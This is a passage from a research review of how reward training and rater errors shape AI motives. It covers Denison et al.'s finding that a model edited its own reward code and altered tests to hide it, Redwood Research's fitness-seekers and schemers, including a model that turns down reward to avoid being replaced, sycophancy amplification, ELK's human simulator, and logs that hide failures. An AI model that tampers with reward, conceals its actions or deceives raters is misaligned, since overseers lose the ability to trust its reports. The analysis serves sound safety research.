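Turner cites experimental support from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that it could game, at first by agreeing with a user's politics and later by altering a checklist so that its work appeared complete. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. Turner reports that it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, which fits his view that such systems don't care about tampering with reward. Anthropic published a higher count of 45 in 32,768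 trials, including 7 in which the model also altered tests to hide what it had done.

Even at the higher figure, the model tampered only about once in 700 trials. But a comparison model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials, so learning milder exploits apparently made tampering somewhat more likely. Because Denison and colleagues didn't train the model on the final task, their result doesn't show how often it would have tampered after being rewarded for it.

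Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments and now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began seeking it early in reinforcement learning, when it would not yet know what reward was. But language models learn about reward in pretraining, so reinforcement learning can reinforce thoughts about it from the start. He also worries that models pick up the stereotype that smart AIs pursue reward and apply it to themselves, and he thinks developers could easily make a model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

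Still, Turner predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he specifies what would prove him wrong. Researchers would have to publish a credible example of a model that, when it can either get reward or complete the task but not both, chooses reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The model would have to develop this preference in standard training, without instructions or demonstrations, and would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. For a stricter version of the prediction, he also asks for evidence that the model was not just imitating descriptions of AI in its training data, such as a replication in a model trained without any text about AI.

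A model can exploit its raters without meeting any of these conditions. If it makes up a citation because made-up citations tend to win approval, that is specification gaming. It could even represent the rater explicitly, working out that this person won't check, and still care only about giving an answer that passes. Turner himself says current models sometimes find unintended ways to appear to meet a specification. He can be right that they do not optimize the reward signal even if they exploit raters' errors on a large scale.

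He counts deceiving the process that assigns reward as an attempt to influence the signal, so a model that lied to its raters could meet one of his criteria. To count as a reward optimizer, though, it would also have to prefer getting approval for a task it hadn't done over completing the task without approval.

### Different motives, same reward

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research proposed the behavioral selection model, a way to think about which motives training produces. A "cognitive pattern" is a tendency that drives an AI model's actions. Those actions affect reward during training, and reward affects how much influence the pattern has on the model that the company deploys. The question is which patterns increase their own influence in this way.

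Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes three families of patterns that would do well. A fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. A schemer wants that influence as a means to a further goal. A kludge is a collection of narrower aims, such as passing tests and telling users what they like to hear, that together earn high reward.

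In the history example, all these models might bluff to careless raters and be honest with careful ones. A kludge might do it because careless raters write shorter questions, a fitness-seeker because it expects the bluff to score well, and a schemer because good scores bring it closer to deployment. If they bluff on the same questions, they earn the same reward.

Something other than reward must then determine which motive emerges. According to Redwood, a single aim that applies everywhere might have an advantage over a collection of narrow ones, because training would reinforce it in more situations. A fitness-seeker also skips the schemer's extra step of reasoning that reward serves a later goal. These considerations are theoretical and apply mainly if training comes close to the highest available reward. If a model never explores certain motives, training may settle on a different one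 that earns less reward.

Reward-seeking is one of several kinds of fitness-seeking. A model might instead care about the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, unrelated to the $\gamma$ in the bound above. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of a task, in which case this model behaves just like one that seeks reward on the whole task. Another kind of fitness-seeker tries to be the model the company ends up using, and will give up reward to do so.

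These motives can lead to different behavior outside ordinary training. Suppose developers honestly offer a model full control of its own reward in an isolated environment. A model that wants reward should accept if it believes them, while one that wants to be deployed should decline, because accepting would give developers a reason to replace it. Redwood warns that if developers train away the motives they notice, the ones that remain may be harder to detect.

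Two variants in the essay's appendix are especially relevant to human raters. One model's main goal is for things to look good to its developers, so that they never see a reason to fix it. The other thinks of itself as a helpful assistant, but it has learned in training that users want whatever earns reward. It might behave better if someone convinced it that a user wanted something else. Either model could exploit raters by representing what people believe or want. Redwood does not count hard-coding the answers to faulty tests as fitness-seeking, because a model can do this by rote, much like a rater-pleasing habit.

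Mallen has since said that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the dominant cause of its motives. The model also leaves out many specific ways motives can arise. He expects motives to keep changing during deployment as AIs gain better memory and communicate more with one another, just as culture explains much of human motivation that natural selection does not. A motive that emerges from training may therefore not last. But if the base policy already produces an exploit, training can make it more common whatever the motive behind it, so the exploit doesn't depend on these later changes.

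## How optimization amplifies a rater's error

If the base policy sometimes produces an output that raters wrongly favor, feedback training tends to make that output more common. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the size of this increase for an idealized version of the training. They study sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false, but their central theorem applies to any behavior.

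### The reweighted policy

In the objective given earlier, $\beta$ multiplied the penalty for moving away from the base policy. Shapira and colleagues multiply that penalty by $1/\beta$ instead, so in this section a larger $\beta$ means more optimization pressure. The policy that does best on their objective is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

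The formula multiplies each output's probability under the base policy by a weight that grows exponentially with reward. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Let $g$ be 1 for outputs that show some behavior and 0 for the rest. The new policy shows the behavior with probability $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the old probability, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]$, gives the theorem:

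$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

A behavior becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that among the outputs the base policy already produces, those that show the behavior have a higher average weight than those that don't.

Shapira and colleagues use one prompt that asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that the user thinks it can. Muscle can't turn into fat. Suppose the base policy agrees with the user 30% of the time, and the reward is 1.0 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting the user. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\beta}$, which raises agreement to about 54% at $\beta = 2$ and about 76% at $\beta = 4$. If the base policy agrees only 1% of the time, the same training raises agreement to about 3% and 7%.

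This calculation doesn't depend on what the model knows about its raters. The model must recognize the user's belief to agree with it, but it doesn't need to know who will score the answer or what that person might overlook. Knowledge of raters could still matter by raising the starting probability in training.

The starting probability determines how quickly the error spreads. In this example, agreement reaches 50% at a $\beta$ of about 1.7 if it starts at 30%, and at about 9.2 if it starts at 1%. Every further tenfold reduction in the starting odds adds about 4.6 to the $\beta$ required. Under the formula, a rarer exploit needs a larger $\beta$ to become common, but only a starting probability of exactly zero prevents it from doing so. Real training, however, may never sample a very rare exploit.

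### Weak and strong optimization

For small $\beta$, the weight $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change in the behavior's probability is approximately

$$\beta\, p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $p$ is the base policy's rate of agreement and $\Delta$ is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. This is the mean-gap condition: weak optimization increases agreement if agreeing answers earn more on average. With $p = 0.3$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, a $\beta$ of 0.2 adds about 2 percentage points. With $p = 0.01$, it adds about a tenth of a point. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification almost disappears when the base policy is confident of its own answer whatever the user believes.

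Average scores can mislead under strong optimization, because the exponential gives the highest-scoring outputs most of the influence. Suppose corrections always score 1 and agreeing answers usually score 0, but one agreeing answer in a hundred is so warm and fluent that it scores 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.05, and at $\beta = 0.5$ training reduces agreement from 30% to 22%. At $\beta = 2$ the rare answer has a weight of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and agreement rises to 93%. A developer who checked the model after light training would conclude that training was making it less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues construct the reverse case, in which a few excellent corrections win only under strong optimization.

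Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing $N$ outputs from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. The change from this best-of-$N$ selection is

$$N\,\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than the one in question. In the muscle example, the selected answer agrees with the user unless all $N$ candidates are corrections. Agreement therefore rises from 30% to 76% with four candidates and to 97% with ten. Only the ranking matters here, so a lead of 0.01 would have the same effect as a lead of 0.5.

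### From raters' choices to the reward

Optimization amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it. To find out where the bias comes from, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs made up of one agreeing answer $y_1$ and one correcting answer $y_0$, both drawn from the base policy. For each pair they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, and they average these over all pairs:

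$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly and the reward model learns from unlimited data, $B$ equals the gap $\Delta$. If the formula is only approximate, the gap is still positive as long as $B$ is large compared with the mismatch between the formula and the raters.

If the gap is 0.5, raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. A policy that starts out agreeing 50% of the time would match the raters' 62% at $\beta = 1$ but would agree 88% of the time at $\beta = 4$, so the raters' mild preference would become a strong tendency in the model.

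Very weak optimization can make agreement less common even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose that 95% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 5% are so obsequious that they win once in 10,000. Raters then choose agreement 57% of the time overall, yet $B$ is about −0.08, because the few answers that almost always lose outweigh the many that win narrowly. Very weak optimization would therefore slightly reduce agreement. By $\beta = 1$, however, training would have almost eliminated the obsequious answers and made the other agreeing answers more common.

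*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this kind of bias in existing human preference data, where raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like answers that seem supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or may hold the same false belief themselves. They also conjecture, but do not test, that if shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses to it.

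### What public reward models favor

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement, using questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and other collections. They adapted the questions so that the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. The researchers scored the answers with three public reward models, which had 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

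On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" The reward models favored correction on most prompts, and the mean-gap condition implies that weak optimization would reduce sycophancy on those prompts.

The researchers next applied best-of-$N$ selection to a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. As $N$ increased, the model agreed with users more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less often on the others. A version trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users more often than the original.

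The selection test is less demanding than it may seem, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts into groups and picked the winning answers. It mainly shows that a reward model's preference carries over from one language model's answers to another's. The comparison with the reinforcement-learning version tests the effect of training more directly, but it involves only one pair of models.

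The figure of 30 to 40% also has weaknesses. Answers written to support a user may sound more assertive or encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. In one prompt, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, so agreement was not always a mistake. The researchers also didn't measure the bias of the people whose choices trained the reward models. The experiments therefore support the link from reward to behavior better than the link from raters to reward.

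### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. They consider all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, and choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Developers could reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output agrees with a false belief:

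$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's agreeing outputs, and $m_0$ is the average over its corrections. In the muscle example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage of agreeing, so agreement stays at 30%. It doesn't fall because the penalty is meant only to prevent an increase. In the example with one very warm answer in a hundred, the penalty is zero at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 1.7 at $\beta = 2$, so developers have to adjust it to how strongly they optimize.

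A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, but they did not test it on a model. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-$N$ selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

To apply the penalty, developers must know which user beliefs are false. A benchmark comes with an answer key, but on questions that raters get wrong, developers would need better answers than the raters have. Penalizing all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

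Developers also need a way to detect agreement, such as a language-model judge or a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues warn that an answer can endorse a belief implicitly or by omission, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's systematic errors. Even a perfect detector of agreement would help only with sycophancy. Developers would not know what to penalize for a blind spot that nobody has noticed.

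### When a reward error does little harm

An error in the reward doesn't always make a policy worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally defined when it can in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a robot that cleans just the attic above one that cleans the other two rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, although it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one.

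This works only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A language model can mix its outputs in any proportion, and Skalse and colleagues prove that for the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or ranks them all equally. Suppose that a correct answer deserves 2, a half-right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, and that raters' only error is to give half-right answers 1.5. They still rank the three answers correctly. But they give an average of 1.5 to a model that always gives half-right answers, which deserves 1, and only 1.2 to a model that is correct 60% of the time and wrong otherwise, which deserves 1.2.

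Almost any systematic error makes a reward hackable by this definition, but a policy that fully maximized the raters' scores in this example would always give the correct answer. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking," since their definition doesn't account for which policies training is likely to reach.

Training can tolerate many random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze a policy gradient method with a grader that marks each output right or wrong and makes mistakes at fixed rates. The outcome depends on

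$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong})$$

If a grader rewards 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, the difference between the two rates, $J$, is 0.5. The policy learns more slowly than it would with a perfect grader, but it still converges on right outputs. If $J$ is negative, the grader rewards a larger share of wrong outputs than right ones, and the policy converges on wrong outputs. When Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards for Python programming tasks, accuracy rose for positive $J$ and fell for negative $J$, as they had predicted.

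That analysis assumes that every wrong output is equally likely to be rewarded. If a grader has a blind spot, some wrong outputs are much more likely to be rewarded than others, and a policy can learn to produce those. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines such a false positive as exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier experiments, that randomly flipping up to 15% of rewards did little damage, while the damage from systematic errors depended on their pattern and not on their overall rate.

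The effect of an error also depends on how consistently it occurs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments in which wrong answers earned a reward if they contained a trigger, such as the word "python." When the trigger always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the model did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with correct rewards.

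These experiments used automatic graders. If human raters reliably approve correct answers, a kind of error they miss only half the time would probably matter mainly when the model can't find the correct answer, as in the history example.

At 80%, the trigger still earned less than a right answer, but it slowed training considerably. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a policy can get stuck on a common output with a fairly high reward before it finds a rarer one with a higher reward, which may explain the slowdown. In a simulation, the best output scored 1, a more common one scored 0.8 and all the others scored −1. The policy first concentrated on the 0.8 output and stayed there for a long time. Raters who overrate a common wrong answer can therefore slow learning even if they give the right answer the highest score.

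The same effect can make an error useful. When Shang and colleagues lowered the reward for the common output from 0.8 to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. Raters who are unfairly harsh on a common, half-right answer might similarly help a model learn to give a fully correct one.

Shang and colleagues also identify errors that make almost no difference. When a policy's outputs score 1 on average, training will usually still discourage a wrong answer if raters give it 0.5 instead of 0, because 0.5 is below average. Errors on outputs that the base policy rarely produces also have little effect, though the proof guarantees this only for a limited period of training. Making an output ten times rarer extends that period by a fixed amount, much as it adds a fixed amount to $\beta$ in the reweighting formula.

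These proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. For a more realistic test, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and judged quality with a separate reward model. They compared the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy with one that ignores errors on outputs scoring below the policy's average. The new measure usually better predicted which reward models would produce the most improvement, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to errors on improbable outputs did not consistently help. Developers therefore have no reliable way to tell which of a reward model's errors training will amplify.

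## Telling the truth or predicting the rater

A model can fit the same human feedback by learning to say what is true or by learning to say what raters would believe. Where raters are right, both policies give the same answers and so get the same feedback.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. They imagine a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video they like. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.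 People would approve of that video too.

An AI that correctly predicts the fake picture must in some sense know about the tampering. The researchers therefore consider adding a "reporter", a part of the AI that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train the reporter on simple cases, where they are confident of the answer, and hope it stays honest in complicated ones.

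The training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* looks up what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that as its answer. They respond to the question "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows:

| What happens | Rater's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
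|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only cases like the first two, the reporters earn the same score, much as honesty at best ties with gaming in Cotra's argument. If the data also includes a case like the third, where the label is wrong, the simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake. The simulator gains from every systematic error in this way, but not from random slips, because it can't predict them.

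Christiano and colleagues mostly set raters' mistakes aside, because training might produce the simulator even with perfect data. They argue that if training had a built-in tendency toward the translator, a small rate of error would not change that. If the translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, for instance, they think training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. If it takes a billion, the rate might have to be near one in a billion. They consider this achievable if people are allowed to say they are unsure and an AI critic points out how they might be wrong, but ordinary feedback is collected far less carefully.

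### Which is easier to learn

The translator is probably simpler when the AI describes the world much as we do. It only has to find where the AI represents the diamond, but the simulator has to model how a person reasons about everything in the video. The translator becomes more complex as the AI's way of describing the world diverges from ours, while the simulator's complexity depends only on the person.

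Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Their imaginary humans see only how many cells are on in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The AI tracks every cell. To answer a question about an object, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up. These patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells in an object, while the humans' rules about how objects behave grow more slowly. Once objects are large enough, predicting the humans takes less information than translating for them.

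Rewarding speed might help, because the translator can reuse what the AI has already worked out about where the diamond is, whereas the simulator has to reason through a person's view of the scene for each question. Christiano and colleagues regard this as one of the more promising approaches but describe a way it could fail. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and decides later whether to steal it. The AI can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can tell whether the diamond is safe. A reporter rewarded for speed could stop at that point and answer that the diamond is safe.

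The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also invited outsiders to propose solutions. Its *ELK prize results* discusses the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, on the theory that a simulator ignores most of that state. ARC replied that a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

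The researchers were looking for a method that works in every case, so their arguments show only that a training method could fail in some conceivable case, not that ordinary training does fail. Unlike the SmartVault, ordinary language models have already learned a good deal about people from pretraining, which helps the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained jointly with the rest of the AI would almost inevitably reuse what the AI knows about people.

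The more complex it is to model a person, the larger the share of mislabeled examples needed for training to favor the simulator. As a simplified model of training, suppose that learning favors whichever policy takes the fewest bits to describe, counting both the policy and the labels it fails to predict. If the simulator takes a million more bits to describe than the translator, and each is 99% sure of its answers, then the simulator saves $\log_2(0.99/0.01)$, or about 6.6 bits, on each example where the rater makes a predictable mistake. It overtakes the translator after about 150,000 such mistakes.

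A third policy may do better than either by telling the truth except where a learned rule applies, such as "an answer with a citation counts as correct". If each rule takes 1,000 bits, it saves more than that once it explains about 150 mistakes. Fifty rules take 50,000 bits, far fewer than a simulator of the rater, but two thousand take 2 million, more than the simulator. A few simple blind spots should therefore produce rater-pleasing habits, and only a large and varied set of errors would favor modeling the rater explicitly. Pretraining favors the simulator by reducing the number of bits it needs.

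Which policy the model learns first also matters. If raters are right on 97% of the training questions, early updates mostly reward telling the truth. Once the model fits those labels, most of the remaining training signal comes from the 3% where its true answers disagree with the raters' labels, so further training pushes it to learn the raters' mistakes. Stopping early might then preserve an honest policy. But this assumes that the model learns the subject before it learns to predict the raters, and a model that starts out good at predicting what people say might learn to predict the raters first.

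### Do networks shrug off wrong labels?

Zack Davis takes up this disagreement in *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a dialogue between the hopeful Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. Doomimir argues that raters' mistakes push a model toward playing the training game. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy, but she can't reconcile it with evidence that neural networks tolerate enormous numbers of wrong labels. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't just make a model slightly worse.

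The dialogue ends before Doomimir answers. A commenter offers item 20 of Yudkowsky's list, which is about raters' predictable errors, as the standard reply. Davis responds that he doesn't think he properly understands that argument yet, and that the outcome seems to depend on how particular networks generalize.

Simplicia's evidence comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, in which Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits using 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one. An image therefore had the right label about 11 times in 101, and each wrong label about 10 times. The best network still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly. Over enough examples, the random labels nearly cancel out, leaving the right label with a small lead.

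The researchers also tried structured noise, which favored some wrong labels over others. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, they made the most common wrong label increasingly frequent. Accuracy hardly changed until that label was almost as frequent as the right one, and then it fell to about 50%. They stopped when the two labels were equally frequent, so they never tested a wrong label that was more common than the right one.

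That is the case Yudkowsky's argument is about. A classifier trained to predict labels learns how often each one occurs, and its answer is the most frequent. If people label a certain kind of 1 as a 7 more often than not, it will answer 7. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove the favorable half of this for errors that fall evenly on all the wrong labels. With $K$ possible labels, certain networks can eventually reach the best possible accuracy as long as the error rate is below

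$$\frac{K-1}{K}$$

When labels are drawn from ten digits, the right label stops being the most common at an error rate of 90%. When a rater chooses between two answers, this happens at only 50%, and a bias that raters share can easily push the error rate above that on the questions it affects.

So the experiments don't contradict Yudkowsky's claim about systematic errors, but they also don't confirm that a network learns what he calls a "psychological concept" of its raters. A network could learn to classify some 1s as 7s without representing the people who labeled them. Representing those people would have helped it little in these experiments, because the noise depended only on the digit, not on the particular image.

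Simplicia still has a point that the loss can be small. If raters mislabel 5% of images, a classifier that copies them also mislabels 5%. But a policy, unlike a classifier, chooses its own outputs, so it can drift toward the kinds that raters misjudge. John Wentworth makes a version of this argument to Eli Tyre in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. He thinks a reward that is slightly off everywhere is fine, and that the problem is a reward that is accurate in most places but wildly wrong in a few.

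Tyre isn't persuaded that this must end badly. He suggests that a huge and varied set of examples might define a concept such as happiness well enough that any remaining ambiguity wouldn't matter. Wentworth agrees that a model would learn a good concept of happiness, and says it could do so without labels. But he doubts that training on ratings would make the model aim at that concept, and expects it to aim at something closer to the rating process. Neither cites an experiment that would settle this.

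### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested a more realistic kind of error in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and checked its answers against the truth. The small model stood in for a human rater supervising an AI that knows more than the rater. Its mistakes depended on the example, as people's do, and the researchers consider such errors much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

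They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong one would get 90% with correct labels, a strong model that scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels recovers half the gap. If it copies the weak model perfectly, it scores 60% and recovers none of the gap.

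On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. Adding a term that encouraged the strong model to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The strong model evidently did more than imitate its teacher: it already had some grasp of the tasks, and the flawed labels were enough to bring much of that out.

Recovery was particularly poor on the task closest to RLHF, predicting the preferences in the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model. No method worked consistently across all settings. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than their raters.

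The strong models did copy many mistakes. On the language tasks, the weak model was right about 60% of the time, reading roughly from the charts. The strong model agreed with it on about 90% of the questions it got right and about 70% of the questions it got wrong. The strong model was therefore wrong on about 34% of all questions, and on about 28% it gave the same wrong answer as the weak model. Not all of these shared mistakes are copying, because some questions are hard for both models and they might have made the same mistake independently. Larger strong models agreed with the weak model's mistakes less often, the opposite of what one would expect if greater capability mainly made a model better at imitating its teacher.

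But in the same paper, when Burns and colleagues gave the weak labels artificial errors that were easy to predict, the strong model copied them heavily. They also warn that imitation may be easier to avoid in their setup than with people. A large model has no particular reason to have learned how a small model errs, but its training data includes an enormous amount about how people think. The finding that larger models copied less may therefore not carry over to human raters.

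*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds theory to these results by deriving upper and lower bounds on the strong model's error in classification. The bounds imply that the weak teacher has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. They also imply that too much training makes the strong model overfit its teacher's labels, which supports stopping early, at least with model teachers.

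For predicting numerical outputs, the paper proves under certain assumptions that the strong model's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 and the strong model's answers differ from the teacher's by 4, the strong model's error is at most 6. If the teacher is a rater whose answers the strong model learns to predict perfectly, they disagree by 0, and the theorem guarantees no improvement.

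### Raters who see only part of what happened

The SmartVault's raters reason correctly from a misleading video. Raters can be misled in this way whenever they see only part of a model's work, as happened with a simulated robot hand that people judged through a camera. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the problem mathematically, and co-author Scott Emmons discusses the paper in AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024).

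Suppose that $G$ is the true value of what a model did, and that a rater who sees only part of it forms an estimate $\hat{G}$. Training on the ratings then favors policies with a high average $\hat{G}$, which is related to the true average by

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{G}] = \mathbb{E}[G] + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where $E^{+}$ is how much the rater overestimates on average and $E^{-}$ is how much the rater underestimates. Compare the policy with the highest ratings to the policy that is truly best. If the first is truly worse but rates at least as high, its $E^{+} - E^{-}$ must be larger. So raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation*. The second is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up real value to impress raters with work they would otherwise have undervalued.

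Both can happen to a model that installs software while the rater reads only its log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10. A failure is worth 2 if the log mentions it, since the user can then fix it, and 0 otherwise. If the log is empty, the rater assumes an 80% chance of success and gives a score of 8.

When an installation fails, the model earns a reward of 2 for reporting the error and 8 for suppressing it, so training favors suppression. When an installation succeeds, the model can leave the log empty and earn 8, or print pages of detail that prove success but waste the user's time. If the wasted time lowers the reward by 1, the detailed log earns 9, and training favors it even though the user would be better off with an empty log.

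By this definition, a habit of suppressing error messages counts as deceptive inflation even if the model has no information about who reads the log. The analysis also holds the rater's beliefs fixed. If raters discovered that failures are often hidden behind empty logs, they would score those logs lower, and suppressing errors would bring the model less reward.

Developers who know what raters see and how they form beliefs can try to correct for the raters' errors. Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes recovers the true values up to a constant, but that in other realistic cases the feedback leaves them ambiguous. For example, if every log were empty and raters thought success was 80% likely, a rating of 8 could mean that success is worth 10 and failure 0, or that success is worth 9 and failure 4. Developers could not determine which was right by collecting more ratings of empty logs.

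## Errors of the reward model and blind spots of people

When a bad output earns a high reward, the error may come from the raters or from the reward model trained on their judgments. Developers can find out which by showing the optimized outputs to people. If people reject outputs that the reward model scores highly, the policy has exploited an error in the reward model. If people also approve of them, but a trusted standard shows they are wrong, the policy has exploited a human blind spot.

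| Reward model's score | Human approval | Correctness | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The policy has improved |
| Rises | Falls | Falls or stays level | Reward-model artifact |
| Rises | Rises | Falls or stays level | Human blind spot |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | People undervalue better outputs |

The people who check the outputs should resemble the original raters and have about as much time as they did. Experts might reject outputs that the raters would have approved, which would make the raters' blind spot look like an error of the reward model.

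The overall approval rate can also mislead. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training, but people approve 66 of its answers before and 78 after. If they approved 54 right answers each time, they approved 12 of the 40 wrong answers before training and 24 after. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people judge to be right, then doubled from 30% to 60%. But if the model also learned to explain its right answers better, so that people now approve all 60, the rate rose only to 45%.

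Developers can correct the reward model's errors by collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and retraining the reward model on them, because raters will mark down outputs that exploit those errors once they see them. Retraining doesn't correct for the raters' own blind spots. Raters will approve an output that exploits one, and the retrained reward model will score it highly again.

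### Overoptimization curves

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early check of this kind, which OpenAI researchers carried out on a model that summarized Reddit posts. They optimized policies against a reward model to different degrees and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimization produced summaries that people liked better. With heavier optimization, the reward model predicted further gains but people's approval fell, which is a clear case of a reward-model artifact. Eventually the reward model's scores were anticorrelated with people's preferences.

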